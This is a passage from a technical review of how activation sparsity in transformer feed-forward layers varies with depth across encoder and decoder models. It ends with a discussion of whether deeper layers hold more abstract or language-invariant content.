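Without the penalty, the encoder is slightly denser on average in T5-Small and the decoder is slightly denser in T5-Base, so neither stack is consistently denser. The Flan-T5 models have gated layers with GELU, so almost none of their activations are exactly zero. With the penalty, the decoder lost a larger share of its active neurons than the encoder did in all four models, while the share of exactly correct answers fell by at most half a percentage point.

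The levels for T5-Base are close to the 2.7% that Li and colleagues found, but the T5 architecture evidently does not guarantee an active fraction that low. In a single training run in 2023, Peng and colleagues used the same published settings, took the missing ones from a public software library, and got an average active fraction of 29.9%. Their model had a test loss of 4.88, or a perplexity of about 130, so it may simply have learned less.

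### Firing rates in the first encoder layer

Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron fires in one T5 layer, the first encoder layer of a released T5-Base. They report that 93.5% of the neurons fire on less than 10% of the tokens, but 99% fire on more than 1%. A few fire on around half.

These figures put rough limits on the layer's active fraction. About 200 neurons (6.5%) have firing rates between 10% and 50%, and nearly all the others are between 1% and 10%. The active fraction must then be at least

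0.065 × 10% + 0.925 × 1% ≈ 1.6%

and at most about 12.6%. The other layers reportedly look similar, but a layer with an active fraction of 1.1% cannot have the same firing rates. Its typical neuron must fire less often.

This layer has no dead neurons, unlike the early layers of the OPT decoders. Some vision encoders do have dead neurons, however, so the contrast may not be due to a general difference between encoders and decoders. In 2024 Oikarinen and Weng found that every neuron in the last block of one large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, was dead. In the second-to-last layer of two other vision transformers, 5.27% and 6.57% of neurons were dead. They counted a neuron as dead if its activation never reached 0.01 on their test images. Vision transformers normally use GELU, so such a neuron may still produce small negative activations.

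### BERT and vision transformers

BERT is also sparse when its activation function allows exact zeros. Li and colleagues trained 12-layer and 24-layer versions with ReLU to predict masked tokens in Wikipedia and books, and the active fractions were below 10%. Their statement that the first and last layers are denser is about T5 and vision transformers, not BERT.

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced the GELU in the released 24-layer BERT with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the original training. Accuracy on a sentiment test fell from 93.5% to 93.1%. More than 80% of inputs then activated less than 10% of the neurons. In a T5 model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated less than 5%. BERT is somewhat denser than T5 by this measure. The measure combines all the layers, so it doesn't show how sparsity varies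 with depth.

Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to turn ordinary feed-forward layers into mixtures of experts. They grouped neurons that often fire together into experts of 32 neurons each and trained a router to choose among them. Each encoder layer of T5-Small has 64 such experts, and the router selected 20% of them for each input. Some experts processed more than 80% of the inputs and others less than 10%, whereas equal use would have given each expert 20%. In the last encoder layer, the inputs to a rarely used expert resembled one another much more than they resembled the inputs to other experts. The most frequently used experts did not specialize in this way.

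A single encoder layer can thus contain both neurons that fire on nearly every input and neurons that fire on only a narrow range of inputs. A layer could be dense because it has more of the general neurons or because its specialised neurons fire more often, and the fraction of active neurons does not distinguish between these causes.

The evidence on vision transformers is mixed. Li and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on 14 million images and found an average active fraction of 6.3%, with the layers at both ends denser than those in the middle. In an appendix, however, they say that a vision transformer trained on a subset of 1.3 million images becomes sparser towards the output. This conflicts with their general summary, although they found that the amount of data made little difference to the overall level of sparsity.

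A small design change can also alter sparsity in the upper layers. In one experiment, each feed-forward layer's output was multiplied by a trainable number that started at zero, so the layer initially added nothing to the residual stream. After training, the layers near the output were sparser than in the ordinary model. Accuracy on training images rose from 46.15% to 46.85%, while accuracy on new images fell from 47.58% to 46.75%. Both models saw the same images and learned the same classes, so the density of the last layers depends partly on how training begins.

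### A newer model with two-way attention

For models released since 2024, the closest comparison is Szatkowski and colleagues' test of LLaDA-8B. This model has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B, but it generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, and every position can attend to the whole sequence. It therefore resembles BERT in both context and training target, although it is not usually called an encoder.

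LLaDA's neuron activations had an average critical sparsity of 68%, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. These averages come from different sets of tasks, and LLaDA's results ranged from 51% to 83% across tasks. On three tasks used to test both models, LLaDA tolerated sparsity only slightly better, so much of the 16-point gap may come from the choice of tasks.

LLaDA's depth profile is the reverse of T5's. On a test of writing code, the earliest and latest layers had the highest critical sparsity, and the middle layers had slightly less. But the two measures count different things. The T5 figures count every neuron above zero, whereas the top-p rule used for LLaDA keeps only the neurons that account for most of the layer's total activation. Two layers of five neurons show how the order can reverse:

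| Activations | Share above zero | Share removed by top-p at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 100% | 80% |
| 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 60% |

The first layer is denser when measured by the count of nonzero activations and sparser when measured by the top-p rule. Both profiles could be correct for the same model if its outer layers have many weakly active neurons and a few very strong ones.

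Szatkowski and colleagues also checked whether the same neurons stay active in LLaDA from one step to the next. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons active in both steps by the number active in at least one. The overlap was very high in the first layers, fell until about four-fifths of the way through the model, and then rose slightly. Neurons in the first layers may respond mainly to the token at their own position, which often stays the same between steps.

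### Why an encoder might differ from a decoder

An encoder's attention is two-way, while a decoder's is usually causal, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) compares the two in the simplest case, where attention gives equal weight to every token it can reach. Suppose three tokens carry the numbers 3, 6 and 9. Two-way attention adds the average, 6, at every position, while causal attention adds the running averages 3, 4.5 and 6. The paper suggests that this greater variety may help a decoder represent many possible continuations. An encoder's feed-forward layers might therefore receive more uniform inputs and activate different neurons, but this is a conjecture, because the paper does not examine feed-forward layers.

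A proper test would require training two models that differ only in which tokens each token can attend to. LLaDA and Llama come closest, but they also differ in their training targets and in how they generate text. T5 provides some evidence against a simple version of the idea, because its causal decoder and its two-way encoder both have denser layers at each end. Voita and colleagues found that in OPT, which is also causal, only the first half of the model is sparse, so causal attention is compatible with at least two different profiles.

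MLP-Mixer is an image model that replaces attention with additional feed-forward layers, which move information between image patches using fixed weights. When Li and colleagues trained one, the first four of its ordinary feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, were almost exactly as sparse as those of a vision transformer. Later layers, except the last, were denser. Attention therefore seems unnecessary for the early part of the sparsity profile, at least for images.

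Some studies tested the effect of training targets more directly. Training a vision transformer on random labels made its early layers sparser and its later layers denser, so targets can change the profile. But a model can have dense layers at both ends without learning to predict masked tokens or missing stretches of text, since the vision transformer trained on 14 million images had this profile and was trained only to label images. Further training on questions left T5's profile largely intact, although such training may do little to reorganise the layers of a model that has already finished its main training. None of these studies trained the same text encoder from scratch on different targets and compared the layers.

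T5's decoder also has cross-attention layers, which look up information in the encoder's output. *Not All Attention Is Equal (2026)* notes that this allows the encoder and decoder representations to play different roles. Cross-attention might leave less processing for the decoder's feed-forward layers, because the encoder has already processed the input. This could explain why the penalty in Runwal and colleagues' experiments reduced activity more in the decoder than in the encoder, but so could the task, since SQuAD requires only a short answer copied from the passage.

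Peng and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on ordinary web text, where short answers cannot explain it. To encourage sparsity, they changed T5-Base's activation function and added trainable offsets to its feed-forward inputs. Training the modified model from scratch made the early and middle layers of both the encoder and the decoder sparser, but applying the changes to an already trained model increased sparsity mainly in the decoder. They suspected that the architecture was responsible and left the question to future work. Neither group removed or varied cross-attention, so its effect on sparsity is untested.

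Li and colleagues directly tested the effect of one architectural feature that both stacks share in T5, the residual connection. In a model with 24 encoder layers, they removed the connection around the feed-forward layer in the seventh encoder layer, so that the feed-forward layer's output replaced its input instead of being added to it. The active fraction of that layer changed markedly and followed a different course during training. It changed much less in the other layers, including those in the decoder. The model's accuracy fell by 1.6%.

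## Sparsity by depth in decoder-only models

The sparsest layers are near the input in some decoder-only models and near the output in others. In at least one model, which layers are sparsest depends on whether one counts the neurons active on a single token or over a longer text. Most of the evidence comes from models that use ReLU or a close variant, because only these have enough exact zeros to count.

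### The 16-layer model and OPT

Geva and colleagues made an early measurement of activation sparsity by depth in their 16-layer ReLU model from 2019, using 4,000 random prefixes from text outside the training set. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. The number fell towards layer 10, where semantic patterns also became more common than shallow ones in their annotations.

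These active fractions are surprisingly high. In *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023), a ReLU language model with 47 million parameters had only 1–10% of the 2,053 neurons in a layer active on average. A larger model, with 262 million parameters and 4,110 neurons per layer, had about the same number of active neurons, so its percentages were about half as high. This larger model is almost the same size and width as the one Geva and colleagues studied, but its active fraction is about a tenth as high. A third model, trained to predict the characters of enwik8, had very different numbers of active neurons in different layers. It was also slightly smaller than the first, at 41 million parameters, but the contrast suggests that the training text can affect how the number of active neurons varies with depth.

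Voita and colleagues ran over 20 million tokens through the OPT models from 2022 and counted the dead neurons, meaning those that never activated. Each layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has over 35,000 neurons, and in some early layers more than 70% of them were dead. In the second half of the model, every neuron activated at least once.

Voita and colleagues also found that living neurons fire least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. A layer's active fraction is the fraction of its neurons that are living times their mean firing rate, so these layers must also have the lowest active fractions. Larger OPT models had more dead neurons and lower firing rates among the living ones. The 350-million-parameter model, which places layer normalisation differently, had no dead neurons.

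Voita and colleagues also found neurons that were not dead but activated only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. The sparse region has no sharp end. They describe the first half of the model as sparse when they discuss dead neurons, but place the sparse stage in roughly the first third when they discuss positional neurons.

### A six-layer decoder

Wild and Anderson measured their six-layer ReLU decoder from 2024 on single tokens, on sequences of 512 tokens, and on batches of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens). In the table, the mean firing rate is the active fraction divided by the used fraction for a batch. The median covers the neurons that fire at least once in a sequence.

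| Layer | Active on a token | Used in a sequence | Used in a batch | Mean firing rate in a batch | Median firing rate in a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3% | 0.6% |

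The first and last layers have similar active fractions, but the first layer uses a small set of neurons often, while the last layer uses a large set rarely. On an average token, the first layer activates about 1,340 of the roughly 4,360 neurons it uses in a batch, and the last layer activates about 980 of roughly 31,300. A neuron in the first layer's set therefore fires on 31% of tokens on average, compared with 3% for one in the last layer's set.

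The median neuron in the first layer fires on about 69 of the 512 tokens, far more than in any other layer, compared with about three in the last. The first layer's high mean is therefore not due only to a few neurons that are almost always active, although it does have such neurons. Of the first-layer neurons that fire in a sequence, a tenth fire on at least 94.6% of the tokens.

Wild and Anderson report a weak correlation of −0.15 between the fraction of neurons a layer uses per token and the fraction it uses per batch, though they call it moderate. A correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation, and the rounded figures in the table give an even weaker one of about −0.05. The correlation is weak because the first layer uses a fairly small fraction of its neurons per token and by far the smallest fraction per batch. Across the other five layers, the correlation is about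 −0.87. The two of those layers with the fewest active neurons per token use the most neurons over a batch, but five layers of one model are too few to establish a rule.

The order of the layers reversed during training. In the first training batch, the used fraction fell steadily with depth, from 97.0% in the first layer to 87.5% in the last. The typical neuron's firing rate dropped early in training in every layer. It later rose in the first layer, while that layer was losing most of its neurons. It kept falling in the other layers, which widened the gap between the first layer and the rest.

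To see how stable the profile is, Wild and Anderson trained the same model with four peak learning rates. The table shows the share of neurons each layer used in a batch at the end of training.

| Peak learning rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.4% | 93.4% | 55.8% | 78.4% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.002 | 24.8% | 83.2% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 92.1% | 98.0% |
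| 0.003 | 13.3% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 86.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.005 | 19.9% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 88.1% |

The first layer always used the fewest neurons and the last two the most, but the size of the gap varied with the setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first layer used almost three times as many neurons as at 0.003, the rate that gave the best performance. The third layer instead used more neurons as the learning rate rose.

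Low neuron use over a batch is not always confined to the layers nearest the input. Wild and Anderson also trained decoders with 10 and 14 layers, each half as wide as the main model. Most of the additional layers used a large share of their neurons over a batch, like the later layers of the six-layer model. But one layer in the middle of the 14-layer model used a very small share, much like a first layer.

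### Where activity peaks in newer models

Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained 28-layer decoders with 1.5 billion parameters, using different L1 penalties, and compared how neuron activity varied with depth. The models' gated layers use ReLU in the gate, so most inactive neurons have an activation of exactly zero. Without a penalty, about 16% of neurons were active on an average token. The first few layers were the least active, and activity peaked around layer 13.

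A mild penalty reduced the average to 0.5% and moved the peak towards the input, to around layer 6. The first two layers became the least active. With a penalty five times as strong, less than one neuron per layer was active on average. The first layer was still the least active, but activity peaked twice, around the second layer and in the last. The models have the same architecture and training text, so the penalty alone was enough to change the profile.

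Individual tokens can differ widely from these averages. In the model with the mild penalty, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times as many as the average token. This maximum showed no consistent trend with depth. Averaged over all layers, more than 30% of the model's neurons were dead, but this figure does not show whether dead neurons cluster near the input as they do in OPT.

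Zhu and colleagues measured a larger model, Nemotron-H-8B, a squared-ReLU model from 2025 trained without a sparsity penalty. It is a hybrid with 52 layers: 24 feed-forward layers, four attention layers and 24 Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state instead of comparing positions. For each of seven feed-forward layers, the table gives the average active fraction over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and the highest fraction for any one text. Layers are numbered by their position among all 52.

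| Layer | Average active fraction | Highest for one text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| 27 | 13.5% | 15.9% |
| 32 | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| 47 | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| 51 | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Of these seven layers, the first is the sparsest and one near the middle is the densest, as in Cetin and colleagues' unpenalised model. However, sparsity rises and falls several times with depth, and data from the other 17 feed-forward layers could change this pattern. The active fraction also depends more on the text in some layers than in others. On one text, layer 51 had almost twice its average active fraction, while layer 1 hardly varied. A profile based on only a few texts could therefore misrepresent the layers near the output.

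### Gated models without exact zeros

Counting zeros would make every layer of most current decoders look fully dense, so Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity instead. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from 2025, critical sparsity averaged over the experts in each layer was roughly the same at every depth. Some experts were much sparser than the average for their layer.

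Their other profile is for LLaDA-8B, the model with two-way attention, whose middle layers were slightly less sparse than those at either end. On the code-writing test, sparsity averaged over all layers was around 80% at every step of filling in the text and declined only slightly from the first step to the last, so the profile is unlikely to be specific to one stage of generation.

The per-layer figures do not show how much sparsity each layer could tolerate on its own, because the top-p threshold is the same in every layer and the 1% limit applies to the accuracy of the whole model. A flat profile means that activation is about equally concentrated at every depth, but layers may still differ in the share of neurons they could lose without harm.

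### Gemma 3n's sparse early layers

The developers of Gemma 3n, Google's 2025 model family, chose which layers would be sparse. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation lists a sparsity setting for each of the 35 layers in the E4B version: 95% for the first ten and 0% for the other 25. A sparse layer should therefore keep about 820 of its 16,384 neurons active for each token. *Gemma3n E2B* shows the same setting in the first ten of the smaller version's 30 layers.

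Designers generally impose sparsity to save computation. Szatkowski and colleagues trace Gemma 3n's sparse layers to *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Google design that limits the number of active neurons. The gated layers of newer models have almost no zeros for a program to skip, so *Spark Transformer* creates zeros with top-k selection.

Finding the k largest of many thousands of scores normally requires sorting them, which can make training up to ten times slower on the chips used for AI. You and colleagues avoid sorting by treating a layer's scores as if they followed a normal distribution. For a layer with m neurons, they set the threshold

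θ = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − k/m)

where Q(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls. To keep 5% of the neurons, the layer needs Q(0.95), or about 1.64, so it keeps the scores that are more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. It subtracts θ from these scores and sets the rest to zero. The number of active neurons is only approximately k, because real scores do not follow a normal distribution exactly.

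To save work, the layer also has to select neurons before computing all the activations. It scores every neuron using one half of the input vector, then processes the other half only for the neurons it selects. For an input of length d and a layer of m neurons, of which k are selected, this reduces the number of arithmetic operations from 4dm to about dm + 3dk. With 8% of the neurons active, that is 31% of the original number. You et al. used the Gemma 2 training recipe to train a model with this level of sparsity and a similar limit on attention. It performed nearly as well as Gemma 2 and generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU.

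Saving computation does not explain why Google made only the first ten layers sparse, and Hugging Face lists the pattern without giving a reason. One guess is that the limit reduced accuracy less in early layers than in later ones, which would fit the sparse first half of OPT. Because the developers chose this pattern, it is not evidence of where sparsity arises by itself. The other 25 layers are dense only in the sense that nothing forces their activations to zero, and many of these activations could still be very small.

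### The profiles side by side

The table sets these profiles beside the one for T5-Base, in which both the encoder and the decoder have denser layers at each end.

| Model | Study | Measure | Near the input | In the middle | Near the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer model, 2019 | Geva and colleagues | Active fraction | Higher than at layer 10 | Falls towards layer 10 | Within the overall range of 10–50% |
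| OPT-66B, 2022 | Voita and colleagues | Dead neurons | Over 70% in some layers | None from halfway | None |
| Six-layer decoder, 2024 | Wild and Anderson | Active fraction | 4.1% | 7.1% (layer 3) | 3.0% |
| Six-layer decoder, 2024 | Wild and Anderson | Used fraction, 8,192 tokens | 13.3% | 71.0% (layer 3) | 95.6% |
| 28-layer decoder, 2026, no penalty | Cetin and colleagues | Active neurons | Fewest | Peak around layer 13 | Below the peak |
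| 28-layer decoder, 2026, mild penalty | Cetin and colleagues | Active neurons | Fewest in layers 1–2, peak around layer 6 | Below the peak | Below the peak |
| 28-layer decoder, 2026, strong penalty | Cetin and colleagues | Active neurons | Fewest in layer 1, peak around layer 2 | Below the peaks | Second peak in the last layer |
| Nemotron-H-8B, 2025 | Zhu and colleagues | Active fraction | 2.8% (layer 1) | 13.5% (layer 27) | 6.4% (layer 51) |
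| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2025 | Szatkowski and colleagues | Critical sparsity | Roughly flat | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| LLaDA-8B, 2025 (two-way attention) | Szatkowski and colleagues | Critical sparsity | High | Slightly lower | High |
| Gemma 3n E4B, 2025 | Hugging Face | Sparsity set by design | 95% in layers 1–10 | 0% | 0% |
| T5-Base, trained in 2022 | Li and colleagues | Active fraction, 1.1–12.0% | Denser | Sparser | Denser |

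Results across decoder-only models are most consistent for the first layer. It has a lower active fraction than the middle layers in the six-layer model and in Nemotron-H, and it is among the least active layers in all three of Cetin and colleagues' models. OPT's early layers are also sparse. Results vary more for the layers near the output, which have no dead neurons in OPT, few active neurons per token in the six-layer model, and a peak in activity in the model with the strong penalty.

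T5 differs from these decoders even when sparsity is measured the same way. T5-Base's outer layers are dense and the six-layer model's are sparse, although both models use ordinary ReLU layers, were trained on C4 web text, and were measured by counting nonzero activations. The models differ in training objective, width and number of layers, and T5's decoder attends to an encoder's output. No experiment has isolated the effect of any one of these differences between the two models.

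### Do surviving early neurons fire rarely or often?

OPT and the six-layer model both use the smallest share of their neurons in early layers, but they differ in how often the used neurons fire. In OPT, these neurons fire least often in the layers where most neurons are dead. In the six-layer model, the first layer has by far the most unused neurons, but those it does use fire about ten times as often as those in the last layer.

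The amount of text is an obvious possible explanation, since Voita and colleagues used about 2,400 times as many tokens as Wild and Anderson used in a batch. A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens would probably count as unused in the smaller sample but as used in the larger one, where it would lower the mean firing rate of used neurons. If more text raised the used fraction of the six-layer model's first layer from 13.3% to 50%, while 4.1% of its neurons were still active on an average token, that mean would fall from 31% to 8%.

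But more text could not reverse the order of the first and last layers, assuming the active fractions stayed the same on the larger sample. Even if every neuron in the first layer were alive, its mean firing rate would be 4.1%, compared with about 3% in the last layer. The first layer's rate could fall below only those of layers 2–4, which would be 6.4% to 7.1% if all of their neurons were alive.

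More text also seems unlikely to activate many more neurons in the first layer, which used 12.2% of them in a single sequence and only 13.3% in 16 sequences. If each further sixteenfold increase in text added another 1.1 percentage points, about 16% would be in use after 20 million tokens, and the mean firing rate would still be about 25%. This is a rough extrapolation, and more varied text could activate more neurons. But in the fifth layer, the same increase from one sequence to 16 raised the used fraction from 50.7% to 86.1%, which suggests that most of the first layer's silent neurons are dead or fire extremely rarely.

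The activation function cannot explain the disagreement, because both models use ReLU. Width is also an unlikely explanation, since the six-layer model has 32,768 neurons per layer and OPT-66B has only slightly more. Comparing one layer with half a model is slightly uneven, but the conflict remains when the six-layer model is split in half. Its neurons fire more often in the first half, with mean firing rates of 9–31% in layers 1–3 and 3–9% in layers 4–6.

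Size and training are the most plausible remaining explanations. Among the OPT models, living neurons fire less often as the models get larger. In the largest models, many early-layer neurons respond only to variants of a single word, such as "school", so they are inactive on nearly every token. The six-layer model may instead have learned to use a small set of first-layer neurons that are active on many kinds of token. Because these models differ in both size and training, this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

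Training settings affect how many early neurons stay in use. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001 raised the first layer's used fraction from 13.3% to 37.4%. Unless the layer's active fraction rose by at least the same factor, the neurons it used must have fired less often on average. Even within the OPT family, one model, OPT-350M, has no dead neurons. A direct test would measure both families on the same text, over short and long samples, and then vary size and learning rate separately.

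### How the choice of text affects a profile

The number of active neurons also depends on the kind of token. In the 28-layer model with the mild penalty, Cetin and colleagues found the lowest average counts on parts of web links, such as "doi" and "gov", and on the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", where the next token is usually easy to predict. The highest counts were on words that carry more information about a passage, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". A sample with many web links could therefore make the same model look sparser than a sample of encyclopedia articles.

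In the same model, the number of active neurons also varied with token position, starting much higher at the first tokens of a text and then falling steeply. An average over sequences of 512 tokens gives these early positions four times as much weight as an average over sequences of 2,048.

Short prefixes may help explain the high active fractions that Geva and colleagues found. They split their training text into sentences to make it easier to annotate and analyse. If they did the same with the held-out text, many of the 4,000 prefixes would contain only a few tokens, and in the 28-layer decoder, positions with little context activate the most neurons. The effect might be weaker in the older model, however, and it would have to be very large to explain the whole tenfold gap between that model and the 262-million-parameter one.

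## Whether deeper layers hold more abstract content

In the 16-layer model from 2019, annotators found mostly shallow patterns in the lower layers and mostly semantic ones in the upper layers. This fits the common view that deeper layers hold more abstract content. But researchers use "abstract" for several properties, and a layer can have one without the others.

### What "abstract" can mean

A neuron that responds to car sales in any wording is abstract in the sense Geva and colleagues used, because it tracks a topic. But it would respond equally to "Anna sold the car to Ben", "Ben bought the automobile from Anna" and "Ben sold the car to Anna", so its activation would not show who ended up with the car.

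Invariance is a stricter standard. An invariant representation stays nearly the same when only the wording or the language changes, but changes when the meaning changes. The representations of the first two sentences should then be close together, and that of the third should be further away, even though the third sentence has the same words as the first.

Some researchers look for relations between items, such as who sold something to whom, or the relation that a seed and a tree share with an egg and a chicken. Others call a layer abstract if neither the current token nor the next one can be read from its content. This is the weakest standard, since random numbers would also meet it.

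### Evidence for a steady rise

The classic evidence that deeper layers hold more abstract content is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed BERT with small classifiers on eight tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each classifier received only the vectors of the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

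They located each task in the 24-layer BERT in two ways. In the first, the classifier received a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights s₀, s₁, … itself. The sum of ℓ × s_ℓ over all layers ℓ then gives the average layer it relied on. In the second, they trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain D_ℓ from adding layer ℓ. The expected layer for a task is

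(1 × D₁ + 2 × D₂ + … + 24 × D₂₄) / (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₂₄)

The tasks fall in the same order on both measures: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Relations between items thus seem to appear in later layers of BERT than simple grammar does.

These averages make the sequence look tidier than it is. If layer 1 raised a score by 20 points and layer 11 raised it by 10, the expected layer would be 4.3, even though neither layer 4 nor layer 5 raised the score. Tenney and colleagues found that the largest gains often came in layers 1–7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9–20. They attribute the early gains to easy cases that shallow statistics can solve. Information for the more semantic tasks was spread across nearly the whole network. The order could also reverse within a sentence. For "he smoked Toronto in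 the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto as a place, and switched to an organisation only after identifying Toronto as the one being "smoked". *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, but with information spread over more layers than the peaks suggest.

Newer studies of autoencoder features in decoders also describe features becoming more abstract with depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looked at features specific to English in Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model. Features in layers 0 and 2 mostly respond to punctuation, function words and parts of words. Those in layers 4 and 8 mostly respond to longer phrases and idioms, and those in layer 15 to lists, styles and the flow of dialogue.

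*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 features from each of five layers of Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model. For each feature, an AI agent wrote a description of which texts activate it and which tokens become more likely when it is amplified. The agent then tested the description on new texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. A language model also rated how clearly each feature's inputs and effects were connected.

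| Layer | Typical features | Active on matching text | Inactive on near misses | Input–output link (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Word fragments, capitals, punctuation | 96.0% | 96.0% | 3.94 |
| 6 | Associations between words | 95.2% | 92.0% | 3.86 |
| 12 | Mixed, with indirect effects on the output | 94.8% | 90.0% | 3.92 |
| 18 | Many semantic features | 90.4% | 90.8% | 3.94 |
| 24 | Features close to the output | 94.0% | 94.0% | 4.28 |

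Only the second column is about abstraction, and it is based on informal inspection. The scores measure how well the descriptions fit. Some features also depart from the pattern. One in layer 0 responds to a king of Swaziland and promotes "Prince" and "Royal", while one in layer 18 responds to the phrase "get it right".

A feature can also be abstract in what activates it and specific in what it promotes, or the reverse. One in layer 12 responds to tourism in general but promotes particular destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia. Of the 215 features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% responded to one meaning and promoted another. Comparing how abstract features are in different layers therefore requires knowing what they promote as well as what activates them.

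### Evidence for a peak in the middle

If abstraction means invariance to language, it tends to peak in the middle layers. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, ran the same 1,000 questions in five languages through LLaMA3-8B, a 32-layer model from 2024. In the first layers, each language formed its own cluster. The clusters moved closer together in the middle layers and separated again in the last ones, though Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others. To check whether meanings also aligned, they compared each question's five nearest neighbours in its own language with those of its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers.

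Encoders show this pattern too. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that the early and late layers of multilingual BERT are more language-specific than its middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes multilingual models in which similarity between languages peaked after the midpoint, about three-quarters of the way through. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises the resulting account as three stages, in which the model maps the input language to a shared concept space, processes the concepts, and maps the result to the output language. It also cites causal evidence that the model uses the shared space, from experiments that moved concepts between prompts in different languages.

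*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) reports evidence that seems to point the other way. Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the vectors for each language. In layers 1, 8 and 16, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. The clusters overlapped slightly more in layer 8, but the researchers conclude that language is a major organising factor at every depth.

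The two findings are compatible because a vector can contain both the language and a shared meaning. Suppose a layer represents each sentence by two numbers, one for its content, which ranges from −10 to 10 and averages 0 in each language, and one for its language, which is 1 for Spanish and −1 for Portuguese. The average vectors for the two languages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every sentence is closer to the average for its own language. But a sentence is 2 away from its translation, while two sentences in the same language can be up to 20 apart. The results of Martins and Dunn therefore rule out a middle layer that discards the language, but not one in which translations share most of their representation.

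Other evidence for a change of phase comes from intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a layer's vectors vary. A curved wire has an intrinsic dimension of one, although it takes three coordinates to locate a point on it in a room. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that intrinsic dimension peaks roughly where layers go from doing poorly to doing fairly well on tests of grammar and meaning. The peak was much smaller on random text and absent in untrained models. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) found that layer 17 of OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model from 2022, best predicted people's brain activity. The error in predicting the next token from a layer's vectors began to fall sharply at the same layer, which suggests a switch from building up content to choosing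 a token.

A more detailed account divides a decoder's processing into four stages. The model first combines tokens into larger units, then builds context-dependent features, then turns these features into candidates for the next token, and finally narrows the candidates. Probing accuracy rises strongly in the second stage, although the model makes little progress there towards predicting the next token.

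### The dispute over the middle layers

If meaning is clearest in the middle layers, vectors from those layers should be the most useful for tasks such as search and classification. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested this with three models on many such tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

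Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, dispute the last point. They used sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else, like the three sentences about the car. A layer succeeds on a set if

distance(original, paraphrase) < the smaller of distance(original, distractor) and distance(paraphrase, distractor)

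When the researchers averaged all the tokens' vectors, the success rate in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in the later ones. When they used only the last token's vector, the rate stagnated in the middle layers or improved slowly. Paraphrases became reliably closer than distractors only in the later layers, and even there many sets failed when the distractor changed an attribute or a relation. Performance on search and classification tasks also dipped at around 40–60% of the model's depth. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

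Both studies find that the final layer is often not the best, but they disagree about whether the middle layers are strong or weak. The choice of models may partly explain the difference. Rizwan and colleagues also trained classifiers to recover the current input token from each layer. These did worst in the middle layers, which were also among the worst at separating meaning from wording. This is a good reason not to measure a layer's abstraction by how hard it is to recover the input token.

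This may also explain how languages can converge in layers that fail the paraphrase test. The comparison across languages has no distractors that use the same words. A layer that tracked only the topic of car sales would place "Anna sold the car to Ben" near its Japanese translation and far from a question about football, but swapping Anna and Ben would not change that placement. The evidence therefore supports a peak in the middle layers well for shared topics and concepts, but much less well for the exact meaning of a sentence.

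### Relations and the double peak

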